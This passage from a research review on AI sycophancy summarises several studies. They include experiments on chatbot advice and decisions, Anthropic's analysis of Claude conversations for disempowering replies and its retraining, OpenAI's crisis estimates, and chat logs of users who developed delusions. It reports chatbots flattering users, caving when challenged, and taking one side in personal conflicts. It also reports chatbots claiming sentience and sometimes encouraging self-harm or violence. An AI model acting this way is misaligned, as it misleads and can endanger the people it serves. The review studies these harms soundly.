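After the lesson on sycophancy, GPT-4o was less likely to repeat a participant's wrong choice at exactly the same place in the ranking. The odds were about a quarter of what the change in the other group would suggest. But GPT-4o was no less likely to include the wrong choice somewhere in its advice, and wrong choices included there tended to make participants' final rankings worse. Those rankings were not significantly more accurate after the lesson.

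Both groups had heard about sycophancy, so the trial tested the additional advice rather than the effect of knowing about sycophancy. It also measured how the chatbot behaved, not whether people got better at noticing when it agreed too much. A lesson could improve the chatbot's answers without making users more alert to sycophancy, and a larger improvement of that kind might be enough.

A short exercise can raise people's scores on an AI literacy questionnaire. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played the part of a language model in training then scored 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in a control group. But that study was about persuasion by AI, and the students in Bo's experiment show that people can know about sycophancy and still miss it.

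### Telling the chatbot to disagree

Users can also reduce excessive agreement by instructing the chatbot to put accuracy first. In Naveed and Fain's study, the accuracy-first version matched the user's stated view in 55% of cases, compared with 72% for the standard model. When pressed to change a correct answer, it ended with the right one 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the standard model.

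Its users liked it less, even though it was also instructed to stay respectful. They gave it 3.7 out of 5 for respect, while the strongly sycophantic version got 4.5, and they trusted it less than the standard model (3.7 against 4.3). They also became less confident in their opinion in 14% of discussions, compared with 4% for the standard model. Some loss of confidence may be healthy on contested policy questions, but the study could not show whether it was justified. When 198 other people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written, the final emails were about equally good.

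Someone who finds an accurate chatbot disrespectful may well switch the instruction off. A warm tone might help, since the warm chatbot that kept to its balanced position was among the most authentic in Sun and Wang's experiment. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it, because their instructions changed both.

In these trials, the researchers wrote the instructions and chose who received them. None tested whether people make better decisions after adding such an instruction themselves, or whether they would keep using it. Tests on models suggest that smaller changes in wording also matter. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models were more sycophantic when users wrote "I am convinced" than when they wrote "I believe", and least sycophantic in response to plain statements. Users may therefore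 get a more honest answer by sounding less certain, but people who feel certain have little reason to try it. One student in Bo's experiment had already told ChatGPT to put honesty before validation, and said it didn't work.

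## An experiment in which sycophantic advice did not polarise decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,510 Americans in which people who initially leaned in opposite directions made more similar decisions after talking to an ordinary chatbot than people who decided alone. This happened even though the chatbot's arguments favoured each person's initial view, which could have pushed them further towards it.

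This experiment included a group that did not use a chatbot, unlike the experiments on personal conflicts. It also recorded decisions, many of them for real money, whereas most earlier studies had recorded opinions or intentions.

### Thirty decisions and a stated leaning

The researchers took their 30 tasks from an existing study of economic decisions, which kept them from picking tasks that suited a particular result. Each participant completed ten of them. Seven of the 30 tasks had a correct answer, such as calculating the total tax on an income of $50,000. The others depended on people's preferences or values, such as deciding how much to pay for coffee or whether to cooperate with a stranger.

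One of the tasks was the dictator game, a standard exercise in economics. A participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. Whatever they send doubles, but there is a 10% chance that it gets lost on the way. They keep the rest. The task had four steps:

1. Participants said whether they were leaning towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount".
2. The researchers randomly assigned them to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or no chatbot.
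3. Those with a chatbot sent it a ready-made message that described the game and their leaning, which they could edit first. They then chatted for between two and a half and four minutes.
4. Everyone decided how much to send and said how certain they were.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and had instructions to be friendly and brief. The more sycophantic one also had an instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

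Suppose that without a chatbot, people who lean towards generosity send $2 on average and people who lean against it send $1. Choices diverge if a chatbot widens this $1 gap and converge if it narrows it. Conlon and Schwardmann measured changes in the gap in standard deviations because some tasks involved dollars and others hours or percentages.

### Slanted arguments and closer decisions

To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed the arguments on each side of every task. In the dictator game, one argument for sending money is that it doubles, and one against is that it might get lost. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify which arguments the chatbot had raised in about 10,000 conversations. Human assistants' labels for a sample matched Claude's 79% of the time, more often than they matched each other's.

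The table shows how each chatbot argued and how people's decisions differed from those made without a chatbot. SD stands for standard deviations.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| How much likelier it was to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning | 29 percentage points | 59 percentage points |
| Share of its arguments that supported the leaning | 62% | 77% |
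| Change in the gap between people's choices | −0.22 SD | −0.03 SD (not significant) |
| Change in the gap between people's confidence in their leanings | −0.07 SD | +0.12 SD |

The gap between people with opposite leanings was about 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot, so the ordinary chatbot narrowed it by roughly a fifth. Both sides moved towards the middle by similar amounts.

Extra sycophancy removed most of this convergence but did not push people further apart than if they had decided alone. It did make people leaning in either direction surer that the right answer lay on their own side, though their choices hardly changed.

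Two conversations about another task, the public goods game, show how this can happen. In the game, three strangers have $3 each and secretly decide how much to put into a shared fund, which grows by a fifth before they split it equally. One participant who leaned towards contributing little told the ordinary chatbot that the return might not be worth the risk. The chatbot said this made sense, but suggested contributing 40 to 50% as a compromise and worked out the payoffs. The participant contributed $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning contributed nothing after the more sycophantic chatbot called their past experience "a valuable guide" and told them to trust their instincts.

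These are only two people, and either might have made the same choice alone. But across the experiment, choices also converged less when the chatbot raised a larger share of supporting arguments. This share predicted convergence better than flattery did.

With the ordinary chatbot, the estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, so the result did not depend on a few unusual ones. In ten, the change was at least marginally significant. The gap widened by a marginally significant amount only in the task about how much people would pay for coffee.

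### What experts had predicted

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85% correctly predicted that the ordinary chatbot would be sycophantic. Assuming that it was, 82.3% expected choices to diverge, and only 10% expected at least as much convergence as the experiment found. Senior researchers did no better than junior ones, and computer scientists no better than economists.

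Experts therefore seem to overestimate the harm of ordinary sycophancy, at least for decisions like these. However, they had answered questions about sycophancy just before making their predictions, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that this may have led the experts to give it too much weight. The 110 experts who went on to predict results for individual tasks expected only slight divergence, averaging 0.08 standard deviations.

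Most experts were also right that sycophancy pushes people's choices apart, since more of it weakened the convergence. They may have overlooked how much useful information a sycophantic chatbot still provides. Only 2.4% of them predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would bring choices together and that extra sycophancy would weaken this effect.

### How people can learn from slanted advice

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people can learn from a chatbot they expect to favour their view, much as a shopper can learn from a salesperson they expect to exaggerate. In their model, advice consists of the chatbot's honest assessment plus a slant towards the user's leaning. Users subtract the slant they expect, then combine what remains with their own view.

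Suppose Ana is inclined to send $2 in the dictator game and Ben $1, while the chatbot's honest advice to either would be to send $1.60. It slants its advice by 40 cents, so Ana hears arguments for sending $2.00 and Ben hears arguments for sending $1.20. If both expect this slant, Ana subtracts 40 cents, Ben adds 40 cents, and both arrive at $1.60. If they then give this figure and their own view equal weight, Ana sends $1.80 and Ben $1.30. The gap between them shrinks from $1 to 50 cents, although each heard advice slanted towards their own view.

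The table shows what happens if they underestimate the slant.

| Actual slant | Slant they expect | Ana sends | Ben sends | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 40 cents | 40 cents | $1.80 | $1.30 | $0.50 |
| 40 cents | None | $2.00 | $1.10 | $0.90 |
| 80 cents | 40 cents | $2.00 | $1.10 | $0.90 |
| 80 cents | None | $2.20 | $0.90 | $1.30 |

Only the part of the slant that users don't expect affects the result. If *w* is the weight they give the chatbot, *u* the unexpected slant and *g* the initial gap, the gap changes by *w* × (2*u* − *g*). Choices therefore diverge only if the unexpected slant is more than half the initial gap. Even if a slant of 40 cents is entirely unexpected, Ana and Ben end up slightly closer together, because the advice Ben hears is still more generous than he was inclined to be.

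The row with a slant of 80 cents and an expected slant of 40 resembles the experiment's more sycophantic condition. Participants who were used to ordinary chatbots got advice from a much more slanted one, and their choices hardly converged. In the model, if everyone came to expect a slant of 80 cents, Ana and Ben would again end up 50 cents apart.

Some of the evidence supports this explanation. With the ordinary chatbot, choices converged by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest, as one would expect if people learn from experience to allow for the chatbot's slant. But frequent users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have paid more attention to the advice.

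The results for the more sycophantic chatbot fit the model less well. If infrequent users underestimate the slant, their choices should also converge less than those of frequent users when the slant is larger, but both groups converged by about 0.03. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that something other than discounting explains at least part of the difference between the groups.

There is better evidence that people learned from the advice. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and, on tasks with a correct answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. They did not converge more in longer conversations, and there was no sign that supportive arguments made people more receptive to opposing ones. These patterns are correlations within the experiment,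 so they can't establish what caused the convergence.

Discounting sycophantic advice also works only if the advice contains useful information. In the number puzzle from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, a chatbot's examples could fit both the user's wrong guess and the real rule. Even a user who suspected the chatbot of being too agreeable couldn't have worked out the rule from those examples.

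Narrative overfitting presents a similar problem, because discounting an answer for sycophancy doesn't make up for the facts that the user left out. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ready-made opening message described the situation fairly neutrally, and only 14% of participants edited it.

### Whether users want more sycophancy

If users preferred more sycophantic chatbots, competition could lead companies to build them. After each chat, participants rated from 1 to 5 how useful and how enjoyable it had been, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. To encourage honest answers, the researchers acted on one of these choices for 1% of participants.

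The more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. People were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this result was marginally significant. About 65% of all choices were for the same chatbot.

These differences are too small to show that people disliked the extra sycophancy much, but it clearly didn't make the chatbot more popular. The choice of model mattered more. People were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than GPT-4o.

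Most of the studies in which people preferred validation compared an agreeing chatbot with one that was less agreeable than people are used to, which may explain why their results seem to contradict this one. The less agreeable chatbot was critical in the conflict experiments by Cheng and colleagues, and it challenged people's political beliefs in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*.

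Naveed and Fain's study included a standard model, which people liked more than the accuracy-first version. They didn't like the sycophantic versions any more than the standard one. Together with Conlon and Schwardmann's results, this suggests that people dislike getting less validation than usual but don't like a chatbot more for giving extra. Companies may already have found roughly the level of validation that users like best.

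What people want from the conversation probably matters too. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which. Afterwards, 54.6% said they would most like to continue talking to the sycophantic one. They were more likely than others to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

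In another of the group's experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They felt the sycophantic one offered more emotional support and recognition, but not significantly more practical advice or new perspectives. Someone deciding how to split $1,000 between savings and shares has less need to feel understood than someone whose relationship is in trouble. Demand for sycophancy could therefore be stronger in personal conversations than in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks.

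### What companies supply

Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether their ordinary chatbot was typical. They sent the opening messages for all 30 tasks, with a version for each leaning, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including models behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 74% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and all were less so than the experiment's more sycophantic one.

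The researchers found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024, but the Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models, mentioned above, found that the tendency to agree with users had worsened. Both findings could be right, because a model's first reply to a question about money doesn't show whether it will give in when a user objects.

In the theoretical paper *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), Cheng and Reshidi show that companies may benefit from extra sycophancy even if users place no value on agreement. In their model, a company advertises how accurate its chatbot is. Users don't know whether it is equally accurate on the topic they ask about, but the company wants them to think it is.

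A well-informed adviser can safely depart further from what people already believe. If users check all answers equally often, a less accurate chatbot benefits from exaggerating, because bold answers make it look well informed. But if users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, bold answers are more likely to expose its mistakes. It can then look more reliable by moving some answers closer to what users already think.

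The paper doesn't show that any company does this. But many people probably check surprising answers more carefully, which is a sensible way to catch false statements. In the model, this habit makes sycophancy advantageous.

### How far the result reaches

The average conversation lasted three minutes, and most of the decisions had little to do with people's lives. Some were hypothetical, and others involved a few dollars. A person who loses a dollar in a game with strangers has much less reason to defend their choices than someone who has just fallen out with their sister. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity is involved, and point to studies of politics and personal conflict.

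The tasks with a moral side come closest to such situations, and the evidence of convergence there was weaker. The gap narrowed by 0.07 standard deviations on moral tasks, which is not significantly different from zero, and by 0.16 on the others. The difference between the two figures is not significant either, so the effect on moral questions remains uncertain.

*DeliberationBench* (2026), a larger study of political questions, found no convergence. Its 4,088 American participants each talked to one of six models, and those in the main group discussed US politics or AI policy. Their views became slightly more polarised, but not significantly more than those of a control group that discussed an unrelated topic (p = 0.07), so a small polarising effect remains possible. Conlon and Schwardmann also note that in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, standard models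 had no effect on political attitudes, whereas models instructed to agree did.

Convergence is not always an improvement, because a generous person who sends a stranger less money after talking to a chatbot hasn't necessarily corrected a mistake. Only the seven tasks with a correct answer can show whether people decided better.

After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people became more certain of their decisions, by 0.16 standard deviations on the tasks with a correct answer and by 0.13 on the 23 tasks without one. Some of the added confidence on the first kind of task was justified, because people also made smaller errors. It's impossible to tell whether it was justified on the other tasks, since there was no correct answer to compare decisions against.

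The more sycophantic chatbot increased certainty even more on tasks without a correct answer, by 0.20 standard deviations. On tasks with a correct answer, it increased certainty by 0.17, but the reduction in errors shrank to 0.04 and was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for differences between participants and tasks. A chatbot can therefore make people overconfident without changing their decisions much.

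The effect of sycophancy may also depend on which part of it people encounter. LaMontagne's article *AI Sycophancy* describes experiments under way at MIT that separately vary how far a chatbot moves its answer towards the user's belief and how reassuring it sounds. The researchers want to find out whether reassurance helps some people, such as those with little confidence, make better use of correct advice.

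Finally, most participants could have moved slightly towards the middle while a few moved much further in their original direction, and the average would not show this. Three minutes is also little time for a user and a chatbot to build on each other's mistakes. The models of spiralling belief discussed below concern much longer conversations.

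## Approval ratings in 1.5 million Claude conversations

In most of the experiments described so far, people talked to a chatbot for a few minutes about a topic the researchers had chosen. Records of ordinary use cover people's own problems, sometimes over hundreds of messages. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 and found that conversations with a severe potential for harm were rare. In a separate set of rated conversations, users rated conversations more favourably when they had at least a moderate potential for harm.

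Mrinank Sharma, the lead author, also led the 2023 study of sycophancy described above. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, so the company was examining its own product.

### What the study counted as harm

The researchers call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves someone in any of these directions.

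Suppose a town plans to clear a forest, and a resident asks a chatbot to help her decide whether to object. If the chatbot convinces her that the forest is only degraded scrubland, it has distorted her beliefs. If it pressures her into putting economic growth first when she cares more about nature, it has distorted her value judgment. If she knows what she thinks but submits a chatbot-written comment that misrepresents it, her action is distorted.

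The researchers don't count losing a skill as disempowerment by itself. Their example is people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The study therefore provides little evidence about cognitive dependence, except where people hand over decisions that depend on their own values.

A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what they did after closing the chat, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands their own health. This could disempower the patient but usually doesn't. They counted disempowerment as "actualised" only if the conversation contained some sign of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

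### How Claude sorted the conversations

To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations. They used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which AI models do the reading:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as routine coding, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 of the 1,499,397 conversations.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the potential for each form of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it was moderate or severe, the model also looked for signs of actual disempowerment.
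3. The tool grouped similar conversations and wrote a description of each group. The users' remarks in these descriptions are illustrative, not exact quotations.

For beliefs, "mild" includes ordinary sycophancy and minor factual errors that Claude left uncorrected. "Moderate" includes validating a questionable belief, and "severe" includes confirming a delusion, such as the belief that the government is plotting against the user.

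To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. This agreement is good enough to show broad patterns but not to measure rare events precisely. Opus rated about 1% of the conversations that passed the filter as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. If it wrongly gave this rating to 1% of harmless conversations, those errors alone could account for the figure. In a separate test, the filter also wrongly removed about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential.

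### Rates by form, severity and topic

The table shows how often each form occurred, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

All the severe rates were below 1 in 1,000, but moderate cases were much more common. Moderate potential for distorted actions means, for example, that someone kept asking Claude what to do about significant decisions.

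Signs of actual harm were rarer. Opus found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations (about 1 in 2,100), signs of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), and no signs of distorted value judgments. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a probable lower bound, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 40% of conversations involved software development, and well under 1% of those had a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. For relationships and lifestyle, the paper gives a rate of about 8%, while a chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%. The next highest rates were 5 to 6%, for health and for society and culture. The overall average therefore understates the risk for someone who uses a chatbot mainly to talk about relationships.

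Disempowerment potential was also more common among users who seemed vulnerable, were attached to Claude, relied on it heavily or treated it as an authority. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In one group of conversations, people called Claude the only one they could talk to, and about half of them described this as unhealthy but kept talking to it.

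### Messages sent word for word

Some users had Claude write their romantic messages. In conversations of 50 to 100 exchanges or more, Claude wrote complete messages, including emojis, and gave advice on timing, such as "wait 3-4 hours". Users asked what to say before nearly every message and sent Claude's text with few or no changes.

This may not harm anyone. People have long asked friends for help with such messages, and a shy person may express their feelings better with help. The researchers therefore classified these conversations as having the potential for distorted actions, not as showing actual harm.

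In a group of about 50 cases, users sent romantic interests, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many said they regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some recipients blocked or rejected them.

Conversations about what other people secretly think or feel provide some of the best large-scale evidence of narrative overfitting. Other people's states of mind were the most common subject of potentially distorted beliefs. Claude seldom made up facts in these conversations. More often, it validated what the user already believed or gave precise answers it had no way of knowing, such as the probability that someone would come back.

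In one group of conversations, Claude treated glances, emojis and the timing of texts as proof that someone was in love with the user. In another, it declared users' spouses abusive or manipulative after hearing only one side. When some of these users added context or expressed mixed feelings, Claude typically took this as a sign that they were playing down the abuse, so further conversation was unlikely to correct its judgment.

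Some of those spouses may have been abusive, and Opus, like Claude, had only the user's account. But most groups of conversations with potentially distorted beliefs escalated as users sought confirmation, got it and built on it. Conversations about right and wrong usually didn't escalate, and people tended instead to ask for one verdict after another about the same situation.

### Why the rate rose in 2025

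Claude's users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under any answer, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. The researchers used these rated conversations to study changes over time because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. They classified 563,612 of the rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025.

Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over this period, especially after May 2025, though it remained below 10%. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 that month, but the rate climbed over several months rather than jumping at their release. Anthropic also reports that its newer models are less sycophantic, which makes it less likely that the models alone caused the increase.

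A change in which conversations people rated may explain part of the increase. As Claude got better at coding, for instance, fewer people may have clicked thumbs-down because of broken code, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated. Personal topics did become more common, but the rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so the shift in topics can't explain the whole increase. Users may also have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. The researchers couldn't separate these causes.

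### What the ratings show

Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The table shows whether conversations that Opus had flagged scored above or below this baseline.

| Form | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Above | Above |
| Distorted value judgments | Above | Below |
| Distorted actions | Above | Below |

People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs kept rating Claude favourably, even though some had ended relationships or lost money because of those beliefs. Most still held them, and someone who thinks Claude has helped them uncover a conspiracy has no reason to rate it poorly.

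The lower ratings for distorted actions may reflect how the researchers found these cases, rather than people changing their minds about Claude's advice once they had acted on it. Many of the cases were identified by expressions of regret, such as "you made me do stupid things", and people who write this are likely to be dissatisfied. Someone who sent a message Claude wrote and was happy with the result would not have been counted. Similarly, remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" helped identify people with distorted beliefs, and grateful users tend to give good ratings.

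The result for distorted value judgments deserves the least weight. When the researchers developed their test for actual cases, they couldn't find a clear example to check it against.

Timing could also explain some of the favourable ratings. Across all conversations, the share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025, while disempowerment potential became more common. Flagged conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when users were more satisfied in general.

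A hypothetical example with two equally large groups of ratings shows how much this could matter. From the early group to the late group, the share of positive ratings rises from 75% to 84%, and the share of flagged conversations rises from 2% to 6%. Even if flagged conversations are rated the same as others within each group, about 82% of all flagged conversations get a thumbs-up, compared with 79.5% overall. The researchers checked that the pattern held across topics, but they don't report a comparison within each month.

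### Who clicks the buttons

Ratings are voluntary, and most people who doubt an answer probably don't rate it. Suppose 100 people get a reply that wrongly takes their side in a quarrel. Ten click thumbs-up, two click thumbs-down, and the other 88, some of whom feel uneasy about the reply, don't rate it. The approval rate is 83%, although only 10 of the 100 people expressed approval.

Missing ratings affect flagged and ordinary conversations alike, so they don't necessarily make the flagged ones look better. They would do so only if users who don't rate flagged conversations are less satisfied than users who don't rate ordinary ones. That is plausible, but the ratings can't show whether it is true.

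The ratings also don't show how the same person would have rated a more critical answer. Randomised experiments come closer to measuring this. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, participants were less satisfied with the accuracy-first chatbot than with the sycophantic ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. This makes it more likely that the pattern in Claude's ratings at least partly reflects a real preference.

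If so, training a chatbot on raw ratings could make it more disempowering. OpenAI had used thumbs-up data in the update it withdrew in April 2025. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models (reward models, as described above) had a similar bias. They had it score answers to 360 AI-written conversations designed to invite disempowering replies. Picking the answers it scored highest did little to reduce such replies, but it didn't make them much more common either, so the model didn't favour them as clearly as users' ratings seemed to.

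### Whether people simply want to defer

People may rate these conversations highly because they want someone else to decide, which can be reasonable. In one of the AI-written conversations, a user with a report due at five hasn't eaten, can't concentrate and asks the AI to "just decide for me". In one answer, the AI firmly tells the user to eat something, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. In the other, it also suggests eating first, but says the user knows their situation best and asks what sounds more doable.

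The automated grader classified the firm answer as disempowering, but the preference model scored it much higher. Many tired people would also prefer it, and it's hard to see what they would lose by following its orders.

Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't harmful in itself and that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". But a user might be glad to have Claude decide when they eat lunch and later wish it hadn't told them to leave their husband. A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation doesn't show whether the user will come to regret deferring. Finding out would require asking users again weeks or months later, and the researchers recommend adding interviews and studies that follow users across several conversations.

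### When people ask Claude what to do

Anthropic's later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), looked more closely at requests for advice. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. In 37,657 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. The most common topics were health (27%), careers (26%), relationships (12%) and money (11%).

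An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships were the topic of 12% of the conversations and spirituality was less common, so relationships accounted for the largest number of sycophantic conversations, about a third. Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong, although it had heard only one side. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

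Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back on what it said and 9% of those where they didn't. Anthropic suggests that Claude's training encourages it to be helpful and empathetic, which makes it harder for it to stay neutral under pressure. The grader's criteria may account for some of the difference, since one of them was whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, and Claude could only fail that one if a user challenged it.

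Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average for other topics. Anthropic gives this as one reason Claude was more sycophantic about relationships, but it can explain very little of the difference. If pushback raises the rate of sycophancy from 9% to 18%, six extra percentage points of pushback add only about half a point of sycophancy. Most of the gap between 9% and 25% must have other causes. One-sided accounts are an obvious candidate, perhaps because they make it harder for Claude to resist when a user objects.

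Some of these users got a more balanced answer first and argued until Claude gave in and flattered them. They probably saw the balanced answer as a mistake they had corrected.

### Retraining Claude

Anthropic used these findings to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It identified typical ways users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and used them to create fictional conversations about relationships. The model being trained wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well the answers followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

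Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. The new models had to continue each conversation as if they had written the earlier replies themselves, which is difficult because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on relationship guidance, and it also improved on other topics.

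In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts seemed anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said that the texts weren't clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic changed many other things between the two versions and did not train a comparison model without the new data, so it can't tell how much the retraining contributed. The test conversations came from people who had used the feedback buttons, so they may not include sycophancy that nobody thought to rate.

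### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI has published estimates for a different group of users, those who show signs of a mental health crisis or emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures for the people who use ChatGPT in a given week:

- 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.
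- 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent.
- 0.15% show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

If 0.15% of a billion weekly users show signs of heightened attachment, that is 1.5 million people. ChatGPT has since grown to about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Press.pl's *OpenAI*, a Polish news report. At the same rate, 1.8 million of them would show these signs.

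This calculation assumes the rate hasn't changed since October 2025, although both ChatGPT and its users have. OpenAI warned at the time that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. Some people appear in more than one category, so adding the three figures would count them more than once.

False alarms are another problem when a condition is this rare. OpenAI compares its system to a medical test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is highly accurate. If the system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 ordinary users for emotional attachment, about 500,000 of the 1.5 million would be false alarms. The system presumably also misses people, particularly those whose attachment shows in how often they return rather than in what they write.

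OpenAI's figures are not directly comparable with those for Claude, because OpenAI counts people over a week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night has many more chances to be flagged in a week than in a single conversation. OpenAI's rate for emotional attachment is 0.15% of users but 0.03% of messages.

The estimates also don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Some of its more than a billion users would be suicidal or psychotic in any given week even if they didn't use a chatbot. ChatGPT may have made things worse for some of them and persuaded others to call a doctor, and the same percentage would include both groups.

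## Chat logs of users who developed delusions

Researchers need complete chat histories, not just counts of warning signs, to see how a person comes to believe something false over weeks of conversation, but few people share theirs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot.

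All 19 logs contained signs of delusions, which psychiatrists define as beliefs that don't change despite conflicting evidence. After a chatbot explained some physics wrongly, one user believed they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another fell in love with a character from a screenplay they were writing with the chatbot. A third believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

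### How the researchers obtained and coded the logs

The Stanford-led team advertised for volunteers between September 2025 and January 2026. It received more logs through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them. Journalists also referred some people whose cases they had investigated. The researchers then left out logs without evidence of delusions.

The study's participants were chosen because they had been harmed, so it can't show how often chatbot users develop delusions. Anthropic estimated that about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations had severe potential to distort users' beliefs, which is a better guide to how rare such cases are. The study also had no comparison group of people who used chatbots just as heavily without coming to harm, so it can't show which chatbot behaviours were unusual. One user contributed 31% of all the messages, and about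 81% of the messages with a known model involved GPT-4o.

The team read samples of the logs and defined 28 behaviours to look for. Gemini 3 Flash then checked every message for them. On a test set of 560 messages, its labels matched those of the majority of human coders 78% of the time. But in the half of the test set drawn at random, Gemini marked the behaviour as present 49 times and the human majority 25 times, so some of the rates below are probably too high.

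| Behaviour | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot says that others admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

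The paper gives two figures for sycophancy overall: more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. Both include messages that mainly restate what the user said, which counts as sycophancy here only if the chatbot adds undeserved approval. The chatbots often added such approval. For example, when one user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might keep it from being sentient, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

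The chatbots responded inconsistently to users in danger. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 17% of cases and encouraged it in 17% or 33% (the paper gives both figures).

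### What happened in long conversations

When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. When the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer. Such messages may prolong conversations, or they may be more common when users are already absorbed. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely to do the same within the next three messages.

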